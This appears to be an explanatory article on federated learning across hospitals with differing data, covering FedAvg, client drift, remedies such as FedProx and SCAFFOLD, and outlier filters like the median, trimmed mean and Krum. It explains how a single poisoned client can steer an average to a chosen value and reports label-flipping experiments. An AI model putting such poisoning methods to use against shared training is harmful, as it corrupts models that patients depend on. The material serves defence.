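# Federated learning across hospitals with differing data, and outlier removal as a defence against unreliable or poisoned participants

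## How do hospitals train a shared model, and how do their data differ?

In federated learning, several data holders train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own raw data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. The method also suits medicine. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) gives medical records as a classic example of plentiful data held in many separate health systems, which cannot easily pool them.

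The server must combine updates that it cannot check. A hospital's update may be wrong because of a fault or an attack, and a common defence is an outlier filter, which discounts updates that are far from the rest. But hospitals treat different patients with different equipment, so an honest hospital's update may also be far from the rest.

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server selects clients, sends them the current model, waits while each computes an update, collects the updates, and uses them to change the shared model. The standard method for the last two steps is federated averaging (FedAvg).

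Let $n$ be the number of hospitals, $m_i$ the number of training records at hospital $i$, and $w_t$ the model's parameters (a long list of numbers) at the start of round $t$. Hospital $i$ copies $w_t$ and then repeats a small correction many times:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $b$ is a small batch of the hospital's records and $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on that batch. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the other way, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets its length. After the last step the hospital holds parameters $w_i$, and its update is $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$. The server then computes

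$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, \Delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}$$

where $p_i$ is hospital $i$'s share of all the training records. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the local models $w_i$. The two forms agree because the weights add up to one.

If every hospital took a single step using all of its records, this average would equal one ordinary training step on the pooled data. In FedAvg, hospitals take several local steps between averages so that they communicate less often, and the two are no longer equal. In *FLamby*, a benchmark of seven medical datasets (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022), each client takes 100 local steps per round. Over that many steps, each local model starts to move towards what best fits its own hospital's data, which is called client drift.

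Averaging works better when all hospitals start each round from the same $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two models had started from different random values. When they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

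Throughout training, the server receives model parameters and never patient records. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so it cannot compare one hospital's update with another's.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

Much of the early work on federated learning assumed phones, which form far larger federations than organisations do. Avent and colleagues put the typical phone population at a million to ten billion devices. The server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and 5% or more of those drop out midway. Any one phone will probably take part only once. Avent and colleagues put federations of organisations at 2 to 100 clients, each with a known identity, and most clients take part in every round.

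One hospital therefore influences the shared model far more than one phone does. In a round with 1,000 equally weighted phones, each supplies a thousandth of the average, while one hospital in a federation of four can supply two fifths. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among organisations. An attacker who controls a hospital can also act in every round and adjust as training goes on. Outliers are also harder to identify statistically when there are only four or six updates to compare.

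Taiwan's health ministry has built a computing centre with a federated-learning platform, according to udn's *衛福部啟動高算力暨聯邦學習平台 16家醫院完成聯邦運算試行*, a news report from January 2026 or shortly before. Four medical centres ran a trial with their branch hospitals, for a total of sixteen hospitals. The health minister, Shih Chung-liang, explained that the ministry could not gather every hospital's electronic records in one place, so it sends the model to the hospitals and combines the results they return. The ministry is also trying this with Mahidol University in Thailand. The report gives no accuracy figures, so it shows only the size of the trial. The number of hospitals may also overstate the variety in the data, since branches of one medical centre presumably share some equipment and habits.

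### What "non-IID" means in a hospital

Statisticians call data IID, independent and identically distributed, when every record is a separate draw from one common source. McMahan and colleagues define the federated version in terms of the loss. Let $F_i(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on hospital $i$'s records, and let $F(w) = \sum_i p_i F_i(w)$ be the loss over all hospitals' records. If patients were assigned to hospitals at random, each $F_i$ would equal $F$ on average. When this does not hold, the data are non-IID and $F_i$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $F$, so a model that does well at one hospital may do badly across the group.

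Data can differ between hospitals in several ways, which Avent and colleagues group by the part of the distribution that varies. Here $x$ is what the model receives about a patient (such as an image or a set of measurements), $y$ is the label it should predict (such as a diagnosis), and $P_i$ is the distribution at hospital $i$.

The disease mix may differ, so that $P_i(y)$ varies. A cardiac hospital sees mostly people with heart disease and a general hospital does not, even if the disease looks the same in both. Or the patients may differ, so that $P_i(x)$ varies while the same findings still mean the same thing everywhere. In FLamby's brain-scan dataset, which comes from three London hospitals, the mean age of the women scanned was 53 at Guy's Hospital and 44 at the Institute of Psychiatry.

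Equipment and protocol change how the same condition looks, so $P_i(x \mid y)$ varies between hospitals. Cyffers and colleagues compared tissue slides from two Dutch hospitals and found strongly different colours, although the proportions of slides with and without tumour matched. In the London data, the two hospitals that used Philips scanners had very similar data, while the third, which used a General Electric machine, differed from both. The third hospital was also the smallest and had the youngest patients, so the scanner may not fully explain the difference. Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, warn that a model trained on data from many devices may learn to recognise the acquisition site instead of the disease.

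Hospitals can also differ in how they label data, so $P_i(y \mid x)$ varies and two hospitals would give the same patient different labels. The skin-lesion images in FLamby got their labels variously from tissue examination, follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy, and a consensus panel might call a borderline mole benign when a pathologist would not. When labelling differs, the shared model has no single right answer to learn, whereas with the other differences it does, at least in principle. Avent and colleagues think some tailoring of the model to each client may then be essential.

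Finally, hospitals hold very different numbers of records. FedAvg turns that difference directly into influence through the weights $p_i$.

### Three natural splits

Most studies of federated learning create artificial clients by dividing a standard image collection so that each piece has an unusual mix of labels. Because such divisions may not reproduce the differences between real sites, Cyffers and colleagues built FLamby, which splits existing medical datasets by where the data came from. Three of these datasets matter most for what follows. The training shares in the table come from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a single-author preprint that tests outlier filters on the same FLamby splits.

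| Dataset | Task | Clients, with share of training records |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Sort skin-lesion images into eight classes | Barcelona 53.4%; Vienna, MoleMax camera 17.0%; Vienna, DermLite camera 14.5%; Queensland 9.7%; New York 3.5%; Vienna, Heine camera 1.9% |
| Fed-Heart-Disease | Detect heart disease from clinical measurements | Cleveland 40.9%; Hungary 35.4%; Long Beach 17.5%; Switzerland 6.2% |
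| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | Rank breast-cancer patients by risk of death | US Northeast 28.6%; US West 18.9%; US South 18.0%; US Midwest 14.9%; Europe 14.9%; Canada 4.6% |

The clients in these "natural" splits are not always single hospitals. The six centres of Fed-ISIC2019 are four institutions, because the Medical University of Vienna used three imaging systems over the years and each counts as a client. A hospital's new data can therefore differ from its old data after it buys a new camera. Cyffers and colleagues merged hospitals into the six regions of Fed-TCGA-BRCA to get clients of reasonable size.

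FedAvg gives small hospitals little influence over the shared model. If the Swiss hospital's update would raise a parameter by 1 and the other three hospitals' updates would leave it unchanged, FedAvg raises it by 0.062, whereas an unweighted average would raise it by 0.25. In the skin-image data, Barcelona has more weight than the other five clients combined. Switzerland has only 30 patients for training and 16 for testing, so each test patient accounts for about six percentage points of its accuracy.

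Cyffers and colleagues measured how much clients' data differ by computing the distance between every pair of clients, once for the features $x$ and once for the labels $y$. They then randomly reassigned the same records to groups of the same sizes and measured again. Their score is the number of standard deviations by which the real distance exceeds the random one, so zero means that the clients differ no more than random groups would. Scores tend to rise with the amount of data as well as with the real difference, so they are safer for comparing clients within a dataset than for comparing datasets.

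The researchers call the Swiss hospital "an outsider" in the heart data and attribute this to its specialism in major heart disease. It is also the smallest client in that dataset, but an outlying client need not be small. In the skin data, the images from Barcelona, which is not a small client, differ most from the others. Four of the other five clients have very similar images but very different labels. That could reflect different mixes of disease or different diagnostic habits. The score cannot separate the two because it compares the labels as a whole, not how two clinics would label the same lesion.

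The breast-cancer regions are harder to interpret. Their scores for labels are high, yet when the same researchers tested whether survival differed between regions, only two of the fifteen pairs passed a lenient 10% threshold, about what chance alone would produce. About 86% of the records contain no death, so there is little to compare. Six hospitals that supplied kidney scans differed no more than random groups of their patients would, although with 12 to 30 patients each, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Cyffers and colleagues say that other measures might give a different answer about which clients are alike. The choice of measure might also change which client a filter identifies as the outlier.

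### Three reasons for an unusual update

An atypical hospital can train honestly and correctly and still send an update that lies far from the others, because its patients, equipment or practice differ. The Swiss heart hospital is a likely example. The shared model should learn from such a hospital, especially if that hospital's own patients will depend on the model.

The hospital may instead be unreliable, meaning its update is wrong by accident. Avent and colleagues list noisy training labels and bugs in the software that prepares the data among the causes, and Malkani adds hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging and label-mapping errors. Label-mapping errors are easy to make with eight lesion classes. If one site numbers the classes in a different order, many of its labels will be wrong even though its images are fine. Someone should contact that hospital to have the mapping corrected.

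A client is poisoned when somebody alters its contribution on purpose. An attacker can tamper with the training data, for instance by swapping labels, or rewrite the update just before it goes to the server. The aim may be to make the model worse in general, or to cause one particular error while leaving overall accuracy intact.

Theorists often model both accidental faults and deliberate attacks as Byzantine clients, a term from the study of distributed computer systems. A Byzantine client may send the server anything, whatever its motive or competence, so a defence that works against Byzantine clients works against both broken scanners and saboteurs. The definition includes the difficult case in which an attacker knows the honest updates and, as Avent and colleagues note, shapes a false one to have a similar size and spread. An atypical hospital is not Byzantine, however strange its update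 looks, because it followed the procedure.

The problem is that the server can assess a hospital's data only through the numbers in $\Delta_i$. Suppose the shared model is a logistic regression, the kind FLamby uses for heart disease, with an intercept that sets its baseline predicted risk. For the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the intercept is the model's average predicted risk minus the recorded share of sick patients. If the model predicts an average risk of 50% at a hospital whose records show that 90% of patients are sick, the gradient is −0.4 and the first step raises the intercept by $0.4\eta$. The increase is the same whether the hospital is a cardiac centre where 90% of patients really are ill, a coding error has marked healthy people as sick, or an intruder has changed their labels.

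The server might be able to use the other parameters to distinguish the cases, because people wrongly marked as sick would tend to have healthy people's measurements. But it would need some idea of what the hospital's real patients look like, and it does not have those data. The measurements also don't always distinguish the cases. In the heart data, the Hungarian and Swiss hospitals differ only moderately in their patients' measurements but more than any other pair in their labels, which is roughly the pattern that mislabelling would leave. Cyffers and colleagues suggest that the Swiss patients may instead have had more severe disease while their measurements stayed close to those of ordinary cases, an explanation they could offer because they knew what kind of hospital it was.

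## Why does training suffer when hospitals' data differ?

Differences between hospitals' data can degrade a shared model even when every hospital is honest and every record is correct. The most studied cause is client drift during local training. A model with one parameter is enough to show how drift works.

### Client drift with two hospitals

Call the parameter $\theta$ and suppose the two hospitals' losses are

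$$F_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad F_2(\theta) = \tfrac{4}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$$

Hospital 1 has its lowest loss at $\theta = 0$ and hospital 2 at $\theta = 1$. The 4 is hospital 2's curvature, which means that hospital 2's gradient grows four times as fast as hospital 1's as $\theta$ moves away from each hospital's own optimum. If both hospitals count equally, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.8$, where the two gradients, $\theta$ and $4(\theta - 1)$, add up to zero.

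With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step multiplies hospital 1's distance from its own optimum by 0.9 and hospital 2's by 0.6. After $K$ local steps the server averages the two results:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,0.9^K \theta_t + 1 - 0.6^K (1 - \theta_t)\right]$$

Training settles where a round no longer changes $\theta$. Setting $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$ and solving gives the fixed point

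$$\hat\theta_K = \frac{1 - 0.6^K}{(1 - 0.9^K) + (1 - 0.6^K)}$$

For one local step this is $0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8$, the right answer. For ten steps it is $0.994 / 1.645$, or about 0.60. For a hundred steps it is 0.50, halfway between the two hospitals' own optima.

Suppose both hospitals start at 0.8. The first local step moves hospital 1 down by 0.08 and hospital 2 up by 0.08, so their average stays at 0.8. The second step is 0.072 for hospital 1, now at 0.72, but only 0.048 for hospital 2, now at 0.88. Hospital 2 has the steeper loss, so it almost reaches its optimum within a few steps and then barely moves, while hospital 1 keeps moving. After ten steps they are at 0.28 and 0.999, which average to 0.64, and further rounds bring the model down to 0.60.

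The same calculation works for any number of hospitals with losses of this shape. If hospital $i$ has weight $p_i$, curvature $a_i$ and optimum $\theta_i^*$, then

$$\hat\theta_K = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i \theta_i^*}{\sum_i p_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = 1 - (1 - \eta a_i)^K$$

Here $s_i$ is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that hospital $i$'s model moves in one round. With one local step, $s_i = \eta a_i$, so a hospital whose loss has higher curvature gets the extra influence it should have. As the number of local steps grows, every $s_i$ approaches 1 and that extra influence disappears. If all the curvatures were equal, the $s_i$ would cancel and there would be no bias, however far apart the optima were.

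In the example, ten local steps raise the average loss from 0.20 to 0.25. Hospital 2's loss rises from 0.08 to 0.31, while hospital 1's falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Extra local steps also make honest hospitals' updates differ more. Starting from 0.8, the two hospitals' updates differ by 0.16 after one step and by 0.72 after ten, which makes it harder for a filter to detect unreliable or poisoned participants by how far their updates are from the others.

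*FedSplit* (2020) shows that the problem is general. Even with exact gradients, taking more than one local step per round does not usually lead to the minimum unless all clients share an optimum. A smaller learning rate helps because the fixed point depends mainly on $\eta(K-1)$, as *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) derives for quadratic losses. In the example, ten steps at a rate of 0.01 settle at 0.78. But the smaller rate loses the speed that ten steps were meant to provide. The distance to the fixed point shrinks by only 22% per round, compared with 82% for ten steps at a rate of 0.1 and 25% for a single step at 0.1.

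Charles (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, describes this trade-off precisely for quadratic losses. Local steps then amount to ordinary descent on a substitute loss, which is easier to descend but has its minimum in a different place. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) examines how much error is unavoidable once the designer has fixed how easy the descent must be. Much of the error can be cancelled afterwards. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proposes training with FedAvg twice, using different settings, and extrapolating from the two results. In the example, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.005 give 0.778 and 0.789, and twice the second result minus the first is 0.800.

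In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) measured drift on images of handwritten characters. They trained a logistic regression across 100 clients, a fifth of which took part in each round, and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. In the "sorted" condition, they divided the images by label, so each client saw few kinds of character. The last column is for SCAFFOLD, their remedy, described below.

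| Local passes over the data per round | FedAvg, sorted | FedAvg, 10% shuffled | FedAvg, fully shuffled | SCAFFOLD, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 | 77 |
| 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 | 152 |
| 10 | 711 | 25 | 6 | 286 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 | 266 |

On shuffled data, extra local work greatly reduces communication. On sorted data, it slows FedAvg, which with five or more local passes needs more than the 317 rounds required when clients take a single step per round. Shuffling a tenth of the data was enough to make extra work useful again. Few hospitals differ as completely as the sorted clients did, so the sorted-data results probably overstate the slowdown a consortium would see.

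### Other routes to harm

Differences in disease mix most directly harm a classifier's final layer, which turns the model's internal features into one score per class. Each class has a baseline score that follows its share of the recorded cases, as the intercept does in the heart-disease model. A clinic with no melanoma records therefore lowers the melanoma score at every local step, until its copy of the model almost never predicts melanoma. At the joint optimum, one such step does no harm because the clinics with melanoma cases raise the score by a matching amount. Over a hundred steps, the increases and decreases no longer cancel, for the same reason as in the two-hospital example.

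Scanner differences cause problems in normalisation layers. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated from the data, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a signal averages 100 on one hospital's scanner and 200 on another's, with a standard deviation of 10 on each. If the server averages these statistics, it gets a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10. A typical image from the first hospital is then normalised to −5 and one from the second to +5, whereas each hospital's own layer would have put them near 0. As a result, later layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on.

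A single shared model cannot fit contradictory labels, however it is trained. If two equally large hospitals give the same mole opposite labels, the best the model can do is predict a 50% chance of each label, even if all the records are pooled. The hospitals would have to agree on a labelling rule or each use a partly separate (personalised) model.

Weighting by size can also harm a small hospital, even if training minimises the weighted loss perfectly. If hospital 1 in the example held 90% of the records, the weighted loss would be lowest at about 0.31 instead of 0.8, and hospital 2's loss there would be 0.96 instead of 0.08. Cyffers and colleagues warn that the final model is likely to overfit or neglect small clients.

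Unequal site sizes need not hurt the model as a whole, though. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) divided brain scans from a research archive among eight simulated sites. Results were better with one large site and seven small ones (for instance, 450 scans and 50 each) than with eight equal sites, especially when scans were scarce, and came close to those from training on pooled data. Presumably the large site had enough scans to train a useful model mostly by itself. The study tested on a common held-out set, so it did not measure how well the model would work for patients at an unusual small site.

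### What the main remedies correct

FedProx limits how far each hospital can drift. Introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018), it adds a penalty to the local loss, so that hospital $i$ minimises

$$F_i(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the shared model $w_t$. If both hospitals in the example fully minimise this penalised loss, training settles at 0.62 for $\mu = 1$ and at 0.76 for $\mu = 10$. The stronger pull is more accurate but closes only 19% of the remaining distance per round, against 65% for the weaker one. So FedProx reduces the bias without removing it, and Le and Dang (2026), in *FedHST*, note that $\mu$ needs careful tuning. In the handwriting experiment Karimireddy and colleagues fixed $\mu$ at 1, and FedProx took more than 1,000 rounds on sorted data however many local passes the clients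 made. They say that tuning might have improved this. FedProx also accepts unfinished local training, which helps if one hospital's computers are slow.

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step. Hospital $i$ keeps a record $c_i$ of its average gradient in the previous round, the server keeps the average $c$ of these records, and the local step becomes

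$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla \ell(w; b) - c_i + c\right)$$

At $\theta = 0.8$ the gradients in the example are 0.8 and −0.8, so once the records are accurate, $c_1 = 0.8$, $c_2 = -0.8$ and $c = 0$. Each hospital's corrected gradient is zero, so neither hospital's model moves, however many local steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's gradient zero at the joint optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges however different the clients are, whereas FedAvg slows down as gradient dissimilarity (the spread of the clients' gradients around their average) grows. SCAFFOLD requires each hospital to send a second list of numbers as long as the model and to store its own list between rounds. Le and Dang consider that too much for phones and sensors, but it should be less of a problem for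 hospitals.

FedNova deals with hospitals that do unequal amounts of local work. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that plain averaging minimises the wrong objective when clients take different numbers of steps. In the example, with a learning rate so small that drift hardly matters, four steps at hospital 1 for every step at hospital 2 would move the resting point from 0.8 to 0.5. This can easily happen by accident. If every client in FLamby's skin-image data made one pass through its data in batches of the same size, Barcelona would take 28 times as many steps as the smallest client. Since FedAvg also weights clients by dataset size, Barcelona's influence would rise from 53% to about 82%. FedNova divides each update by the amount of local work that produced it before averaging. With ten plain steps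 at each hospital, FedNova is the same as FedAvg and also settles at 0.60.

To handle differences between scanners, *FedBN* (2021) proposes that each hospital keep its own batch-normalisation layers and that the server average only the rest of the model. It assumes that hospitals differ in their inputs but have a similar mix of labels. Where the mix of labels differs, using local statistics could do harm, because at a hospital whose patients are nearly all ill, normalisation would subtract part of the signal that marks illness. *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, a review by ur Rehman, Lopez Pinaya and colleagues (2023), reports that averaging these statistics across centres helps when the data are skewed. A consortium therefore has to know how its hospitals differ before it can choose whether to average them.

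FedOpt, another family of methods, leaves local training unchanged but scales the server's step for each parameter according to the size of its past average updates. Le and Dang point out that when hospitals' updates to a parameter are large but opposite, they average to nearly zero, so the scaling may enlarge the step where the hospitals disagree most.

### FLamby's comparison on real hospital data

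For each of FLamby's seven datasets, Cyffers and colleagues trained models on the pooled records, on each client's records alone, and with several federated methods. They set the number of rounds so that federated clients made about as many passes over the data as pooled training needed. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores on each client's test set, so in the heart disease dataset the Swiss hospital's 16 test patients together count as much as Cleveland's 104.

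Federated training matched pooled training on only two datasets, heart disease and breast-cancer survival, both small tables of measurements fitted with linear models. On kidney scans and skin images, some federated methods beat local training but did worse than pooled training. On tissue slides, lung scans and brain scans, the researchers found no sign that collaboration helped, although they write in the caption to their results chart that federated methods improved on local ones. Several methods failed to converge on the lung scans.

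FedAvg was the best federated method on the tissue slides and brain scans and remained competitive elsewhere. FedOpt methods did best on the two tabular datasets.

Differing data does not explain the whole shortfall. The kidney scans differed between hospitals no more than they would between random groups, yet federated training still did worse than pooling. On the heart data, which include a clear outlier, federated training did as well as pooling. Other parts of the design could explain some of the gap. For the kidney, skin and heart data, the researchers used an adaptive optimiser called Adam for pooled training but plain gradient steps for the federated clients. They also acknowledge that the cap on rounds may have stopped some methods early. For the heart data, they normalised each hospital's measurements separately, which removes some of the difference between hospitals before training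 starts.

### Studies of real hospitals from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies that kept each hospital's data separate, as in practice, found little or no loss in performance. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* trained a model at sites in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to outline regions on tissue slides. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1, was 0.754 with federated training and 0.719 with pooled data. The researchers suggest that averaging may have prevented overfitting but say the cohort is too small to be sure.

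*Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* used images from real hospitals but simulated the federation. The table gives the mean error in degrees for one spinal angle, the sacral slope, at four hospitals.

| Hospital | Trained alone | FedAvg | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCN | 5.87 | 5.05 | 6.86 |
| BOR | 6.51 | 4.87 | 6.55 |
| IST | 11.14 | 5.42 | 5.15 |
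| MAD | 16.49 | 6.93 | 7.04 |

FedAvg more than halved the error at IST and MAD, which had few images, and changed it much less at BCN and BOR. It had lower errors than pooling at three of the four sites, but errors varied so widely between patients (the standard deviation for pooled training at BOR was 14 degrees) that this may be due to chance. FedProx did worse than FedAvg here, so a remedy for drift can reduce accuracy where drift is a minor problem.

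Drift may have been a problem in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, which trained a model across three sites with one local pass per round. In preliminary runs, more local passes made performance drop abruptly, and the researchers think FedAvg's sensitivity to differing data may be the reason. More rounds improved the model at some sites and worsened it at others, so the choice of when to stop favoured some hospitals over others.

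The effect also depends on how the data differ. In *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation*, federated training with one network design for all centres matched pooled training on heart MRI. On fetal ultrasound, however, models from Algeria, Egypt and Malawi transferred poorly to higher-resolution images from Spain. Letting the Spanish centre keep its own network design improved results at outside centres, such as one in Sierra Leone.

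Comparing federated training with pooled training is informative only when the pooled model works. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports balanced accuracy on the Berlin test set of 0.554 for the pooled model, 0.477 for FedAvg and 0.473 for FedBN, where guessing scores 0.5. FedAvg classed nearly every patient as having cancer in the lymph nodes, and FedBN classed nearly none that way. The reported rates imply only 32 test patients, so the differences between the three scores are weak evidence about the effect of federation.

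Hospitals that report only AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks abnormal records above normal ones, can fail to notice that the model misses many abnormal records. *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Villegas-Ch, 2026) used sensor records from industrial and medical devices, not patient records. Its federated model had an AUC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect, but detected only 53% of the abnormal records, against 99% for the centralised model. Among records from medical devices, it detected 29% of the abnormal ones. The model's predicted probabilities had become less reliable, so a cut-off could miss abnormal records even though the model ranked them correctly.

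### Artificial splits

Researchers often create artificial clients with a Dirichlet split. As *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) explains, they draw a random set of shares for each label, one share per client, and deal out that label's records accordingly. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. When $\alpha$ is near zero, one client might get almost all the melanomas, while large values give every client about the same number. The method varies the disease mix and the number of records, but a melanoma looks the same at every client because all the images come from the same collection. Researchers can therefore learn little from it about the effects of different scanners or labelling habits.

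Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, split MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, in this way to predict readmission within 30 days. Pooled training scored 0.86. FedAvg scored about two points lower under a mild split (0.842 at $\alpha = 2$) and five points lower under a stronger one (0.806 at $\alpha = 0.7$). Between the mild and stronger splits, the worst-off client's score fell more than the average, from 0.839 to 0.757.

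*OmniMed-FL* (2026) reports an average macro-F1 of 0.297 for clients training alone under a severe split ($\alpha = 0.1$, five clients). Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, so a client with few examples of some classes scores badly. FedAvg reached 0.662 and FedProx 0.737, but with two runs each and standard deviations of about 0.08, these results don't show which is better. A version of SCAFFOLD adapted to AdamW, another adaptive optimiser, collapsed to 0.070. The researchers attribute the collapse to their adaptation and not to SCAFFOLD itself, which was designed for plain gradient steps. A consortium that adds SCAFFOLD to an existing training set-up could make the same mistake.

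*Med-MMFL* (2026) compared six federated methods in 16 medical settings and found no overall winner. FedProx performed best in seven, mostly where the data differed between clients, while FedAvg and SCAFFOLD did best mainly where the data were alike. These results favour FedProx when hospitals' data differ, but the spine study, which used real hospitals, found the reverse.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends splitting the data along real boundaries for the main test and using Dirichlet splits as a controlled supplement. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* supports that advice. Pooled training generally did best at each real site and training alone did worst. When the researchers simulated sites that differed only in size, smaller sites generally gained more from collaboration than larger ones, but the gains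 at the real sites did not follow that pattern.

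## How does an outlier filter decide which updates to discount?

An outlier filter replaces FedAvg's average with another rule for combining updates. These rules differ in how they measure distance and in what they discard. Suppose six equally weighted hospitals send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 4.0 for a single parameter, and the server assumes that at most one update is bad, so $n = 6$ and $f = 1$. The mean is 1.52, larger than five of the six updates.

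### Why a plain average fails

A single participant can move an average to any value. The first five updates add up to 5.1, so if the sixth hospital wants the mean to be −10, it sends $6 \times (-10) - 5.1 = -65.1$ instead of 4.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that this works for any weighted average. To make the result equal a chosen target $U$, client $n$ sends

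$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{p_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} p_i \Delta_i\right)$$

A small weight $p_n$ offers no protection, because the client can compensate by sending larger numbers. An attacker who cannot see the other updates cannot reach $U$ exactly, but can still move the model far from where it should be.

Bad updates can do harm without being extreme. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) randomly divided images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of the machines, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. These two trained normally and sent gradients of moderate size. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The first two rules described below, the median and the trimmed mean, kept it at 87.2% and 86.9%. This was an easy case for these rules because the random division made the honest machines' gradients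 similar.

### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median sorts the hospitals' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. In the example it gives 1.05, and it would still give 1.05 if the sixth hospital sent 4,000. The server does not need to estimate $f$, but the method works only if fewer than half of the hospitals are bad.

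The trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the others. If $\Delta_{(1),k} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(n),k}$ are the sorted values for parameter $k$, the result is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n - 2f} \sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(i),k}$$

In the example, the server discards 0.7 and 4.0 and averages the rest to get 1.10. It trims both ends because it does not know whether an attacker will push the average up or down, so it always discards some honest values. The assumed $f$ must be at least as large as the real number of bad clients, but Yin and colleagues note that setting it much too high can reduce accuracy. In small consortia, the trimmed mean can equal the median. With four hospitals and $f = 1$, or six and $f = 2$, only the middle two values remain after trimming, and their average is the median. Malkani confirmed this in all 500 runs on the heart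 data.

Under either rule, a hospital can lose its influence on one parameter and keep it on another, so the combined update may be one that no hospital sent. Suppose three hospitals each learn something about a different parameter and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is a third for every parameter, but the median is zero, so taking the median leaves the model unchanged in that round.

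Yin and colleagues prove error bounds for both rules, on the assumption that all records come from one common distribution. With $n$ clients, $m$ records at each and $f$ bad clients, the distance from the best model is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

for the trimmed mean, with an extra $1/m$ for the median. The first term is the harm done by bad clients and the second is ordinary sampling error. No rule can improve on this sum in general. The harm shrinks as $m$ grows because honest clients with more records from the same source compute increasingly similar gradients, which leaves a bad client less room to hide. Hospitals with different patients would compute different gradients however many records they had, so this reassurance does not carry over to them.

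The theorem for the median also requires the number of clients to be more than four times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm that grows with the amount of data. Six hospitals cannot meet that condition with any useful model. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but it assumes that extreme gradients are rarer, and its full error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

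If each of $d$ parameters is off by a small amount $\delta$, the whole update is off by $\delta\sqrt{d}$, which can be large when there are many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, without Yin and colleagues' stronger assumptions about the gradients, parameter-by-parameter rules can do worse than the best possible rule by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. For skin images, Malkani trains only a final layer that turns 1,280 image features into scores for eight classes. Even this layer has about 10,000 parameters, so the worst-case factor is about 100.

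### Rules that drop whole clients

Krum, the best-known rule of this kind, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Blanchard and colleagues designed it to find one update with many close neighbours. For each client $i$, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, which form the set $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

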